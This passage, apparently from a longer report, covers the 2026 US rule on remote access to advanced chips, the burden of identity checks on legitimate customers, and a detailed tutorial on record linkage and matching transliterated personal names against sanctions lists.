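The US government now requires a similar check from companies that sell or host advanced chips. It had long restricted exports of the chips, but not renting them remotely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls. BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent one in another country.

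The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect while the public could still comment. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it has "knowledge" that the centre will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or to one whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. Country Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The licence requirement also covers re-exports and transfers within a country. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions.

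"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, according to the Wiley alert and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

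The total can include several data centres if they share resources and work as one. If it also covers all the listed-country customers together, as Morrison Foerster's wording suggests, failing to identify one customer's parent company can change whether a licence is needed. Suppose a data centre rents 5 million units of processing performance to each of three companies with Chinese parents. The true total is 15 million, but if the operator recognises only two of the parents, it counts 10 million and concludes that nobody needs a licence.

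The knowledge standard applies at the time of the transaction. The Export Administration Regulations, which the new rule amends, have long defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and they allow the government to infer it from wilful avoidance of the facts, so an operator cannot protect itself by declining to ask who owns its tenants. The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out robust due diligence on customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. But a company can investigate carefully and still miss a parent company, and so not know that it needed to apply for a licence.

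A single check at the time of sale is not enough, because a tenant's ownership can change through a takeover while its name, account and payment details stay the same. If a data centre later begins to provide significant computing power to a listed-country company, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The new control exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

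The same rule also uses the ultimate parent to grant permission. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, subject to reporting. The dangerous error here is a false match, because an exporter that wrongly linked a Malaysian firm to an American company with a similar name could ship the chips without the required licence.

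A data centre's tenant may also be working for somebody else. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, on behalf of Alibaba. Tracing the tenant's shareholders might not reveal such an arrangement, because the connection is a service contract. The US rule covers indirect access and computing power provided "to or for" a listed-country company, so operators have to ask whom their tenants serve as well as who owns them.

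Malaysia has taken a simpler approach for now. It is advising data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Singapore-based Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Operators can check seven names much more easily than the ownership of every tenant, but checking names will not identify a new company acting for one of the seven.

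### The burden on legitimate customers

Stricter identification also affects customers who have broken no rule. EconoTimes collected posts from Claude users with Chinese passports. One reported that Anthropic revoked access after a review had accepted the passport. Another passed a check on 31 October, faced a second on 12 November and lost the account. Other users kept their accounts after similar checks. In October, Meduza reported complaints from users who said they had lost access after showing a Russian passport.

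The rules that Meduza summarises concern location, employment and ownership, and do not mention nationality. A Chinese citizen who lives in Canada and works for a Canadian company is an eligible customer, and closing that person's account because of their passport would be a false match. The posts do not prove that this happened, because Anthropic may have had other evidence, such as earlier access from China or use of an unauthorised reseller. The inconsistent outcomes are still a reason for concern. By 12 November, Anthropic had published no totals for identity checks or account closures. Without those totals and the results of any appeals, nobody outside the company can estimate how many eligible customers it has turned away.

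Some users also described support pages that redirected in a loop, and a form on which they could not change the document type they had selected. These faults affect accuracy as well as convenience, because they block complaints from people the provider has wrongly refused.

The loss of privacy is easiest to justify when a document provides the information the provider needs. Requiring passports and selfies could make it expensive to run 20,000 fraudulent accounts, because the operator would need thousands of people or convincing forgeries, and the provider could notice the same face on several accounts. These checks are much less useful for enforcing the ownership rule. An employee of the Singapore firm with the parent in Shenzhen could present a genuine Singaporean passport, which wouldn't help Anthropic find the parent. For a corporate customer, shareholder records would be more informative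 and less intrusive.

Providers can also leave some identification until after an agent has caused harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace a harmful AI agent to the account behind it without registering every agent in advance. The victim of a scam can't see which account is running the agent, and the AI provider can't see that the account is being used for a scam. An authorised investigator therefore places a distinctive signal, such as an unusual reference code, in something the agent will read, and the provider searches its logs for that signal within a short period. In tests with operators who were not trying to evade detection, exact codes identified the right session almost every time. For operators who rewrite incoming text to remove such codes, the researchers instead put the signal in the meaning of the text, so that the agent can't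 discard it without losing information it needs for its task.

This method would spare most customers an identity check, but it requires the provider to keep logs of what they write. It also cannot enforce an ownership rule. Chocron and colleagues trace an agent to an account, and if that account belongs to a proxy reseller, the investigator still has to find out which of the reseller's customers sent the requests. A barred company that uses Claude for ordinary programming would also give nobody a reason to investigate.

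Another way to limit the burden is to check only customers above a minimum amount of use. A start-up that rents twenty chips is far below the US threshold on its own, whereas Anthropic's ownership rule applies to customers of any size. But a data centre cannot ignore its small tenants, because several of them may belong to the same parent or count towards the same total. It could reasonably ask every business tenant to name its ultimate parent, and reserve full investigations for large customers and groups of accounts that appear connected.

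The US rule can also delay companies that are not trying to hide anyone. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that lenders have delayed loans to data centre companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Lenders increasingly require proof of a US export licence before releasing money to buy advanced chips. This affects part of a $48 billion lending boom in Southeast Asia. A company with no Chinese customers may have to wait for its loan while the bank checks its paperwork.

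## How record linkage scores a pair, and where it loses true matches

Most of the checks described so far compare two records, usually one from a customer file and one from a list. Record linkage does this in several steps, and a true match can be lost at any of them. The software cleans the fields, picks the pairs worth comparing, compares them field by field, turns each comparison into a score and applies thresholds to the scores. It then groups matching records into entities, and staff review the uncertain cases.

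Suppose a deny list has a Russian businessman under the name Yevgeniy Zaytsev, and a bank's customer file has him under Evgenii Zaitsev. Both are ordinary ways of writing his name in Latin letters. Both records give the same birth date and city.

### Cleaning the fields and choosing the pairs

Cleaning puts every record into the same fields and the same format. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, a survey by Binette and Steorts (2020), gives the example of a sentence about where John Smith lives, which software has to split into a house number, street, town and state. Removing full stops and ignoring capital letters would have prevented Apple's missed match on the Slovenian software firm.

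Cleaning also has to separate missing values from wrong ones. If a clerk enters 1 January 1900 for an unknown birth date, the software will treat it as contradicting the real date unless cleaning replaces it with a blank.

The next step, blocking, selects the pairs the software will compare. South Africa's national HIV laboratory data contain over 2 billion test records, or about two billion billion possible pairs. The simplest blocking rule keeps only pairs that agree exactly on one key, such as a postcode.

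Blocking is as old as computerised linkage. Binette and Steorts describe a 1959 project in which Newcombe and colleagues linked 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. There were 3.9 billion possible pairs, and the computer could link only ten records a minute. The program therefore compared only records whose family names had the same phonetic code, so it could still match a husband recorded as Ayad in one file and Ayot in the other. It found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

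Fellegi points out in *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage* that the system treats every pair it doesn't compare as a non-match. No threshold can recover such a pair, and no reviewer will see it. In *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) give the example of two records for the same woman, one under Salomea Skłodowska and the other under Marie Curie. No blocking rule based on names would select them for comparison.

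Fellegi's ideal blocking key is a field that is rarely wrong and has many possible values. Few fields are that good, so most systems use several keys and keep a pair if it agrees on at least one of them, according to *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage*. This helps much less if the keys tend to fail together. In a hypothetical set of 100 true matches, both names agree in 88 pairs, only the surname differs in 2, only the given name differs in 2, and both names differ in 8 because the two records use different spelling systems. Each name differs in 10 pairs, so if the differences were unrelated, a system using each name as a key would be expected to lose about one match, but it would lose eight. Adding birth date as a third key would save nearly all of the eight, including the Zaytsev pair.

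Many newer systems search for candidate pairs with embeddings, which represent each record as a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. Pavani and colleagues found that a single index of this kind missed 67 true pairs in a music database, and that combining differently configured indexes recovered only 11 of them. In a file of five million records, looking up exact identifiers found seven true pairs that the combined indexes had missed. Two records can share an identifier but lie far apart in an embedding if the rest of their text differs.

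### Turning agreement into a score

For each remaining pair, the software records which fields agree, which disagree and which are missing. It can also allow for partial agreement, using string comparison to measure how close two spellings are.

Probabilistic record linkage still widely uses the scoring method from Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). The method gives each field two probabilities: m, the probability that two records agree on the field if they belong to the same party, and u, the probability that they agree if they belong to different parties.

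Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Typing errors and house moves lower m. Two strangers born within the same 30-year span have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a birth date, so u for date of birth is about 0.0001.

The fields contribute to the score as follows:

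- A field that agrees adds log2(m/u).
- A field that disagrees adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is negative if m is larger than u.
- A missing field adds nothing.

The unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the odds that the two records match. With plausible values for four fields, the contributions are these:

| Field | m | u | If it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.9 | 0.001 | +9.8 | −3.3 |
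| Given name | 0.9 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Birth date | 0.95 | 0.0001 | +13.2 | −4.3 |
| City | 0.8 | 0.05 | +4.0 | −2.2 |

A pair that agrees on all four fields scores 33.5 bits. The software then adjusts the score for how rare matches are. If one in a million random pairs is a match, it subtracts 19.9 bits. That leaves 13.6 bits, or odds of about 12,000 to 1 that the records belong to the same person.

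The Zaytsev pair agrees on birth date and city but not on given name or surname. It scores 13.2 + 4.0 − 3.3 − 3.3 = 10.6 bits, and the odds of a match fall to about 1 in 650. Matching names would have added 16.3 bits, but the mismatches subtract 6.6 instead. If only the given name had differed, the odds would still have been about 14 to 1 in favour of a match, or about 1.4 to 1 if only the surname had differed.

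Fellegi and Sunter also allow u to vary with the name. If one person in 100 has a certain surname, agreement on it adds 6.5 bits, but if only one in 100,000 has it, agreement adds 16.5. This makes the score much better at telling namesakes apart. It doesn't help someone with a rare surname whose two records spell it differently, because the extra bits are added only when the surnames agree.

### Two thresholds and a review band

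Fellegi and Sunter's method sorts pairs of records into links, non-links and possible links. The operator sets the highest acceptable rates of linking two different parties and of rejecting a true match. For every possible pattern of agreement and disagreement, the software divides the pattern's probability among true matches by its probability among non-matches, then ranks the patterns by this ratio. It declares links from the top of the ranking until it reaches the limit for false links, and non-links from the bottom until it reaches the limit for missed matches. People review the pairs in between.

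Fellegi and Sunter prove that no other rule with the same error rates sends fewer pairs to review. The idea behind their proof is that linking a pattern adds some true matches and some false ones. With a fixed limit on false matches, the software should start with the patterns that add the most true matches for each false one.

Suppose the bank declares a match when the odds are better than 100 to 1, and dismisses a pair when they are worse than 1 in 100. A pair that agrees on every field is then a match, and a pair that differs in one name goes to review. The Zaytsev pair, at 1 in 650, is dismissed, so nobody reviews it. The right thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of error would do.

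Operators can't rely on getting the error rates they choose. Binette and Steorts report that staff who linked the 1990 US census to a follow-up survey set their thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of pairs, partly because the theoretical error rates don't hold in practice. Robach and colleagues cite several studies in which linkage software overestimated the probability that its links were correct. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (2019) calls the promise of the method "elusive" because fulfilling it requires a very good statistical model of how fields agree.

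### Estimating m and u without labelled pairs

An operator rarely has a large set of pairs already labelled as matches or non-matches, so the software usually has to estimate m and u from unlabelled pairs. Fellegi and Sunter showed that this is possible with three fields. They counted how often the fields agreed singly, in twos and all together, which gave them seven equations in seven unknowns: an m and a u for each field, and the number of true matches.

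*Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) reports that a method called expectation–maximisation, or EM, has since become standard. It works like this:

1. The software starts with rough guesses for m, u and the share of pairs that match.
2. It uses these guesses to calculate the probability that each pair is a match.
3. It estimates m and u again, counting a pair with a probability of 0.7 as 0.7 of a match and 0.3 of a non-match. If the probabilities add up to 1,000 over all pairs, and to 900 over the pairs whose surnames agree, the new m for surname is 0.9.
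4. It repeats the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

EM can separate the two groups without labels because true matches tend to agree on many fields, while strangers usually agree on only one or two. But the groups it finds may not be "same person" and "different people". In a file with many families, they might instead be "same household" and "different households".

Blocking also limits which values an EM run can estimate. Splink's *Estimating model parameters* shows a run on pairs that share a first name and surname. The software could estimate values for birth date, city and e-mail address, but not for the names, because every pair agreed on them. Estimating the values for names requires another run with a different blocking rule.

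A second run can still give the wrong values. In the earlier example of 100 true matches, blocking on surname leaves 90 pairs, of which 88 also agree on given name. EM would then estimate m for given name at about 0.98, when the true figure is 0.90. Blocking on given name would inflate the value for surname in the same way. The eight pairs that differ in both names are missing from both runs, so EM underestimates how often names differ. Each name difference then subtracts 5.5 bits from the score instead of 3.3, and the odds for the Zaytsev pair drop from 1 in 650 to about 1 in 13,000.

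### When one cause changes two fields

Adding up the scores is valid only if the fields are independent among true matches and, separately, among non-matches. An error in one field of a true match must not make an error in another more likely, and a chance agreement on one field of a non-match must not make a chance agreement on another more likely. In one example, Fellegi and Sunter assume that errors in names are independent of errors in addresses.

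The Zaytsev pair breaks this assumption. Writing his name in a different spelling system changed both the surname and the given name. The model subtracts 3.3 bits for each difference, so it counts one cause as two pieces of evidence against a match. If each name differs in 10% of true matches and the differences are independent, both should differ in 1%, but in the example of 100 matches, both differ in 8%.

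One remedy is to treat the two names as a single comparison with four outcomes: both agree, only the surname differs, only the given name differs, or both differ. Fellegi and Sunter's theory allows such combinations, and Fellegi's tutorial suggests combining given name and sex. With this change, "both differ" subtracts 3.6 bits instead of 6.6, so the Zaytsev pair scores 13.6 bits and its odds rise to about 1 in 81.

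Those odds are still poor, but they are inside the bank's review band, so a person would see the pair. Correcting the independence error cannot improve the odds much further, because a shared birth date and city are weak evidence when only one pair in a million matches. For the pair to become a probable match, the software would have to treat the two spellings as versions of one name, or compare another field, such as a passport number.

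Other remedies keep the fields separate and add terms to the model for the dependence between them. In *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage*, Daggy, Xu and colleagues (2013) plotted the correlations in a county health department's patient registry that a model that assumed independent fields failed to explain, then added terms for the largest ones, which improved the fit. In the simulations in Enamorado, Fifield and Imai's *Supplementary Appendix for the Simulation Studies* (2018), models that allowed for dependence kept both error rates under control. These models also estimated parameters more accurately, even when few people appeared in both files.

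Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage is "quite robust against departures from independence" if the files contain enough identifying information. A 2019 study by Xu and colleagues, described by Binette and Steorts, supports this. It found that allowing for dependence made little difference when the fields were good at telling people apart, but improved accuracy when they were poor at it.

A deny-list entry often has only a name, a birth date and a place, which puts many identity checks in the less favourable case. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whom the errors affect. An m of 0.9 is an average over everyone in the file, and it may be close to 1 for people whose names have one usual spelling and far lower for people whose names are transliterated from another script.

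The US state of Georgia used a cruder rule that required voter registrations to match official records exactly, so a different spelling of a name could put a registration on hold. Binette and Steorts cite research showing that the law could mainly affect non-white voters.

Dependence between fields can also make a model classify too many pairs as matches. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage* uses first name and sex as an example. Two strangers have about a 50% chance of being the same sex, but if both are called Mary, they almost certainly are. Agreement on sex then adds almost no evidence, yet the model still adds nearly a full bit to the pair's score.

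When many fields are correlated, this excess match weight adds up. *CVPL* (2026) tested the Fellegi–Sunter method on data altered as a publisher might alter it to protect privacy, while preserving the correlations between fields. The method linked 93% of the records, but only 13% of its links were correct. This task is harder than ordinary screening because the records were deliberately altered.

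### Grouping records into entities

Software that scores each pair of records separately can produce inconsistent links. It may link record A to B, and B to C, but not A to C. The usual fix is transitive closure, which treats all records connected by a chain of links as one entity.

Transitive closure can recover true matches that the earlier steps missed. A third record for "Marie Skłodowska Curie" could match both records in Lauren and colleagues' example, which would link them even though the software never compared the two directly.

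The same mechanism can join two different parties. Pavani and colleagues describe two restaurants named Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle, with different addresses and phone numbers. A third record contains only the name. Nothing in it conflicts with either restaurant's record, so it matches the Portland record with a score of 0.91 and the Seattle record with 0.88. Transitive closure then merges the two restaurants without comparing them. A nearly empty customer record with a common name could join two people in the same way.

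Pavani and colleagues tested a safeguard that they call verified merge. Before joining two groups, the software picks up to three typical records from each and compares them across the groups. A single clear conflict is enough to stop the merger. They measured the results with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

| Data | No chaining | Transitive closure | Verified merge |
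|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific citations | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Place names | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| Five million personal records | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

Transitive closure helped a lot on the citations, where most links were correct, but badly hurt results on the personal records, where only half were. Verified merge was never far behind the better of the other two methods on these three sets. It did worse on a large music database, scoring 0.277 against 0.540 for the method without chaining.

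Grouping can also split one party into several entities. Suppose a customer has five records, three under an old address and two under a new one. If the only link between the two sets scores just below the threshold, the software treats the customer as two entities, and a deny-list entry that matches the old address will not apply to the accounts at the new one.

Lauren and colleagues tested methods that use the pattern of links around each record. They can keep a link of middling strength inside a tightly connected group and cut a lone link between two such groups. On 50,000 synthetic records of historical people, one of these methods, Leiden, took less than a second and achieved 91.2% recall and 95.2% precision, compared with 81.5% and 94.3% for transitive closure.

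Leiden needs some labelled records for tuning. Repeated runs can give slightly different groups, although over 99% of the groups stayed the same across five runs on the South African data. Leiden also relies on there being several records for each person. When the software compares a new customer's only record with one list entry, there are no surrounding links for Leiden to use.

### Review, and how the losses multiply

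Reviewers can lose true matches that the software has found, as the first reviewer at Halifax did. Sometimes the records don't contain enough information for anyone to decide whether they match. Binette and Steorts reproduce two reports of deaths in El Salvador's civil war, one for "Julian Andres Ramos Rojas" and one for "Jiliam Rmaos", with the same date and municipality. The reports could refer to one man, or to a father and son who died on the same day.

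Overall recall is the product of the shares of true matches kept at each step. If blocking keeps 90% of true matches, scoring sends 95% of those to a reviewer or declares them matches, and review confirms 98% of what remains, overall recall is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.84.

| Step | Share kept | True matches left, of 1,000 | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 90% | 900 | 100 |
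| Scoring and thresholds | 95% | 855 | 45 |
| Review | 98% | 838 | 17 |

Each step looks acceptable on its own, but together they miss 162 of every 1,000 true matches. Blocking accounts for 100 of these, so even with a perfect matcher and perfect reviewers, recall would be only 90%. An operator that wants to find more matches should start by adding blocking keys, even though the matcher and the reviewers are easier to observe.

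Lauren and colleagues could measure some of these losses because they knew which records in their test data belonged together. For the historical people, blocking limited recall to 92.5%, and applying a threshold and transitive closure reduced it to 81.5%. For the South African patients, blocking limited recall to 96.9%, and the same steps reduced it to 92.7%. These figures don't include any losses in human review. With the Leiden method, recall came within two percentage points of the limit in both cases, so blocking had excluded most of the matches that were still missed.

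The multiplication is correct only if each percentage refers to the true matches that reached that step. Pairs that are hard to block are often hard to score as well, so a team that tested its matcher on all true matches, including those that blocking would have removed, would get a figure below 95%. Multiplying that figure by 90% would count some losses twice. A team that tests the matcher only on pairs that came through blocking will measure 95%, but if it reports that as the recall of the whole check, it overstates the true figure by 11 percentage points.

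## Aliases, spelling and transliteration in personal names

The Zaytsev pair scores badly because two clerks used different rules to write the same man's name in Latin letters. Other pairs fail because somebody married, took a pseudonym or left out a middle name. A method that handles one of these differences is often useless for another.

### How one person comes to have several names

| Cause | One record | Another record | What can connect them |
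|---|---|---|---|
| Legal change | Cassius Clay | Muhammad Ali | A note of the earlier name |
| Marriage | Marie Skłodowska | Marie Curie | A note of the earlier surname |
| Pseudonym | Samuel Clemens | Mark Twain | A note of the pseudonym |
| Nickname | William Clinton | Bill Clinton | A table of common nicknames |
| Dropped patronymic | Yevgeniy Petrovich Zaytsev | Yevgeniy Zaytsev | A comparison that tolerates missing words |
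| Word order | Yevgeniy Zaytsev | Zaytsev Yevgeniy | A comparison that ignores order |
| Typing error | Zaytsev | Zaytsrv | A count of differing letters |
| Transliteration | Yevgeniy Zaytsev | Evgenii Zaitsev | Rules for the original script |

A patronymic is a name formed from the father's first name. Russian documents include it, and foreign ones often leave it out.

One person's records can contain several aliases and spellings. After the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, four US Inspectors General (2014) reviewed what government agencies had known about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, one of the two bombers. A translated Russian memorandum gave his surname as Tsarnayev and contained a report that he had considered changing it to Tsarni. Another file listed the alias Tamer Tsarnayev, and a travel record had the spelling "Taarnaev". His YouTube display name was "muazseyfullah" until about 12 February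 2013, so the FBI argued that nobody could have found the account before then by searching for his name.

### Aliases that only a record can connect

The alias "muazseyfullah" is too unlike the name Tamerlan Tsarnaev for a string comparison to connect them. Loosening the comparison enough to match them would also match almost every customer to almost every entry on the list. A language model may match Mark Twain to Samuel Clemens, but only because its training text links the two names. There may be no such text for a private person's pseudonym.

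An alias that doesn't resemble a person's name can help a name search only if somebody has recorded it. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents 755,540 labelled pairs of records from OpenSanctions, a database that combines sanctions lists, registers of politicians and similar sources. Only 13.8% of the entities have a recorded alias. The figure may be higher for people alone, since the data also include companies and records of who held which office. Some sources also put alternative spellings in the main name field.

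OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher found 99.4% of the true matches in a test sample, but blocking had kept only pairs that shared something such as a fragment of a name or a passport number. The sample therefore excluded records of one person that had nothing of that kind in common, so high recall on it doesn't mean that a matcher copes with unrecorded aliases.

Combining lists reveals more aliases, because one government may know a name that another doesn't. Once an analyst establishes that two entries describe the same person, a customer who matches either name can trigger an alert for both. Linking entries across lists is a large part of the work at OpenSanctions, where 82% of the true matches in the data connect records from different sources.

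More aliases also mean more false matches, because a nickname that thousands of people use will match thousands of customers. Some sanctions lists therefore grade their aliases by quality, and an operator can require a matching birth date before a low-quality alias triggers an alert.

Recording former names on a protection list can endanger some of the people on it. If the clinic's patient Anna Berg marries and becomes Anna Lind, the clinic has to keep both names so that its agent can recognise her. But some people change their names to escape a violent partner, who could use the list to find them. The clinic could let the agent check a name against the list without letting it read the list.

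### Why one name has many spellings

Transliterated names are at least related to the originals, but they are difficult to match because one original name can have several Latin spellings, and different original names can share the same spelling.

Written Arabic normally omits short vowels. The usual spelling of Muhammad has only four consonants, M-H-M-D, so whoever writes it in Latin letters has to supply the vowels. Muhammad, Mohammed and Mohamed are all common results.

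Spelling also follows the sound system of the receiving language. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested sanctions screening with names as they would appear in a Turkish bank, where Abd al-Rahman becomes Abdurrahman. Turkish writes the name as one word, as people pronounce it, with the *l* in *al-* changed to match the *r* that follows. A clerk who follows the Arabic letters keeps the *l* and usually writes two words, and each spelling is correct under its own rules.

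Competing transliteration standards cause many of the spelling differences in Russian names. The system that the US and British governments use for place names turns Евгений Зайцев into Yevgeniy Zaytsev, while the international standard for machine-readable passports turns it into Evgenii Zaitsev. Tsarnaev and Tsarnayev differ because some systems write the Cyrillic letter *е* as *ye* after a vowel and others always write *e*. There are several standards for transliterating Cyrillic but none that everybody follows, so the FBI was imprecise when it told the Inspectors General that there is no standard.

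The mapping between Chinese surnames and their romanised spellings is many-to-many. People with the surname 張 usually spell it Zhang in mainland China, Chang in Taiwan and Cheung in Hong Kong, where the spelling follows Cantonese pronunciation. But a mainland passport with the surname Chang normally belongs to somebody with a different surname, 常. Software that treats Zhang and Chang as equivalent will correctly link some records of the same person, but it will also match records of unrelated people.

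A Latin spelling alone doesn't identify the original name. The name in its original script often does, and sanctions lists frequently include it. Of the 7,103 people on the UK and EU lists that Huyut used, 5,090 also had a name in a non-Latin script. A bank or AI provider that asks customers for their names in the original script can compare those directly, but not when one of the two records has only a Latin spelling. In the OpenSanctions data, 3.8% of pairs consist of a Latin name and a non-Latin one, and language models used as matchers also make many of their errors on these pairs.

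### Comparing the spellings

Ignoring capitalisation, a routine part of data cleaning, can cause errors. The lower-case form of I is i in English but dotless ı in Turkish, where i has its own capital, İ. Huyut therefore converted names to lower case by Turkish rules, replaced accented letters with plain ones and removed punctuation.

Edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The distance from Yevgeniy Zaytsev to Evgenii Zaitsev is 3, because a program has to delete the first Y, change the final y of the given name to i, and change the y in the surname to i.

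Suppose another customer is a woman called Yevgeniya Zaytseva. Russian given names and surnames usually end in *-a* for women, as in the surname of Tsarnaev's mother, Zubeidat Tsarnaeva. A program can turn Yevgeniy Zaytsev into Yevgeniya Zaytseva by adding two letters, so the distance is 2. A screen that allows two edits would flag her but miss him.

Jaro–Winkler similarity was designed for short strings such as names. Let *m* be the number of letters the two strings share at roughly the same positions, and *t* half the number of those letters that are out of order. The Jaro score is the average of three fractions: *m* divided by the length of the first string, *m* divided by the length of the second, and (*m* − *t*)/*m*. Winkler's addition raises this score by a tenth of the difference between it and 1 for each matching letter at the start of the strings, up to four letters.

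For Yevgeniy and Evgenii, six letters match in order, so the Jaro score is (6/8 + 6/7 + 1)/3, or 0.87, with no bonus for shared opening letters because the first letters differ. For Yevgeniy and Yevgeniya, the Jaro score is (8/8 + 8/9 + 1)/3, or 0.96, and the bonus for four shared opening letters raises it to 0.98. The bonus makes sense if typists seldom get the first letter wrong, but it puts a name at a disadvantage when its first letter depends on the transliteration standard.

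Token-set similarity splits each name into words (tokens) and ignores their order. If every word of one name appears in the other, the score is 100, so reversing a name or dropping a patronymic doesn't lower it. A customer recorded only as "Yevgeniy" therefore also scores 100 against every Yevgeniy on the list. When two names have no word in common, the usual software compares their letters instead. It doubles the number of characters that the names share in the same order and divides by their combined length. Yevgeniy Zaytsev and Evgenii Zaitsev share 13 characters, including the space, out of a total of 31, which gives 26/31, or 84 out of 100. Yevgeniya Zaytseva, the feminine form of the name, scores higher against Yevgeniy Zaytsev, at 94, than this alternative spelling does.

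Huyut's screen raised an alert at a score of 85, so it would flag the woman but miss the man by one point if the list had only that spelling of his name. The screen compares a customer's name with every Latin spelling in an entry, so adding the passport spelling to the list would fix this case. The name Abd al-Rahman is harder for this method because one clerk may write it as two words and another as one, so the words don't line up when the names are split.

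Phonetic keys replace a name with a code for its approximate sound. Soundex, the best known, keeps the first letter and turns the next few consonants into three digits, with similar consonants sharing a digit. Zaytsev and Zaitsev both become Z321, and Tsarnaev and Tsarnayev both become T265. But Yevgeniy becomes Y125 and Evgenii becomes E125, so a program that requires equal keys will reject the pair. Typing errors can also change the key. "Taarnaev" is one edit away from Tsarnaev, but its key is T651.

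| Comparison with Yevgeniy Zaytsev | Evgenii Zaitsev (the same man) | Yevgeniya Zaytseva (a woman) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (lower is closer) | 3 | 2 |
| Jaro–Winkler, given name | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Token-set similarity | 84 | 94 |
| Soundex, given name | Different key | Same key |
| Soundex, surname | Same key | Same key |

All four methods rank the wrong person closer, so a threshold low enough to match the right person would also match the wrong one. The methods treat all letters alike, but in Russian names a final *-a* usually distinguishes a woman from a man, while the choice between *y* and *i* may depend only on which transliteration standard a clerk used. The Chinese example has the same problem. Zhang is three edits from Cheung, another spelling of the same surname, but only two from Huang, a different surname.

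One remedy is to convert names to a standard spelling before comparing them. For Russian names, a program could replace *ye* with *e* and then *y* with *i*. Yevgeniy Zaytsev becomes Evgenii Zaitsev, so the distance between the man's two spellings falls from 3 to 0, while the woman's name remains two edits away. The same rule turns Tsarnayev into Tsarnaev, but it would also turn the Spanish surname Reyes into Rees, a Welsh surname. The program therefore needs some evidence of a name's origin before it applies the rule, or it should use the converted spelling only to find candidates and then use other fields to decide whether they match.

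Multilingual embeddings represent names as vectors, so names in different scripts can be compared by the angle between their vectors, without a conversion rule. Huyut used the embedding model BGE-M3 to find the three nearest list entries for each customer, in any script. An entry triggered an extra alert if its similarity was at least 0.79 and the token-set search had not already found it. The screen found 69% of Turkish spellings of Arabic names without embeddings and only 74% with them. Embeddings helped more with Russian names, because their list entries often included the Cyrillic original.

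Alongside these gains, alerts for 12,200 synthetic customers rose from 5,823 to 7,383, an increase of 27%. Huyut had chosen the 0.79 threshold in a pilot to limit extra alerts to an average of one for every ten ordinary customers. The limit of three nearest entries can also hide a true match, because if four people on the list have almost identical names, the right one may come fourth. The token-set search had a similar limit of five alerts per customer.

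The methods fail on different pairs of names, so an operator can combine them to find candidate matches, as with blocking keys, and then use fields other than the name to rule out false matches.

### Two men with the same name

Sometimes two records have the same name but refer to different people. Smith and colleagues show two entries from Pakistan's list of proscribed persons for men named Khalid Mehmood. One is from Lahore and the other from Attock, and they have different fathers and national identity numbers. OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher scored the pair 0.98 out of 1.

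That matcher combines 18 features, including shared words, edit distance, phonetic similarity, dates and identifiers, into one score. The two records agree on name and country, and the matcher gave the conflicting identity numbers too little weight to offset that. OpenSanctions prefers to catch every possible match and let analysts reject the false ones, so Smith and colleagues set the matcher's threshold at 0.15. In their test, 14.1% of all pairs were false matches and 0.4% were missed matches. The low threshold explains many of those false matches, but this pair would have passed almost any threshold.

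Both men are on the list, so a bank that confused them would still stop either one. But if Pakistan later removed one of them, a database that had merged the two could delete the other man's entry or keep blocking the man who was removed. A third Khalid Mehmood, who is on no list, may also trigger an alert whenever he opens an account.

A rule that two different identity numbers always mean two different people would separate the men. The rule is sound here because both numbers come from the same national register, which should give each person only one. But how much a conflict should count depends on where each value came from. The same rule would be unsafe for passport numbers, which change when a passport is renewed, and for birth dates that reached the list second-hand.

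### A misspelled visa search

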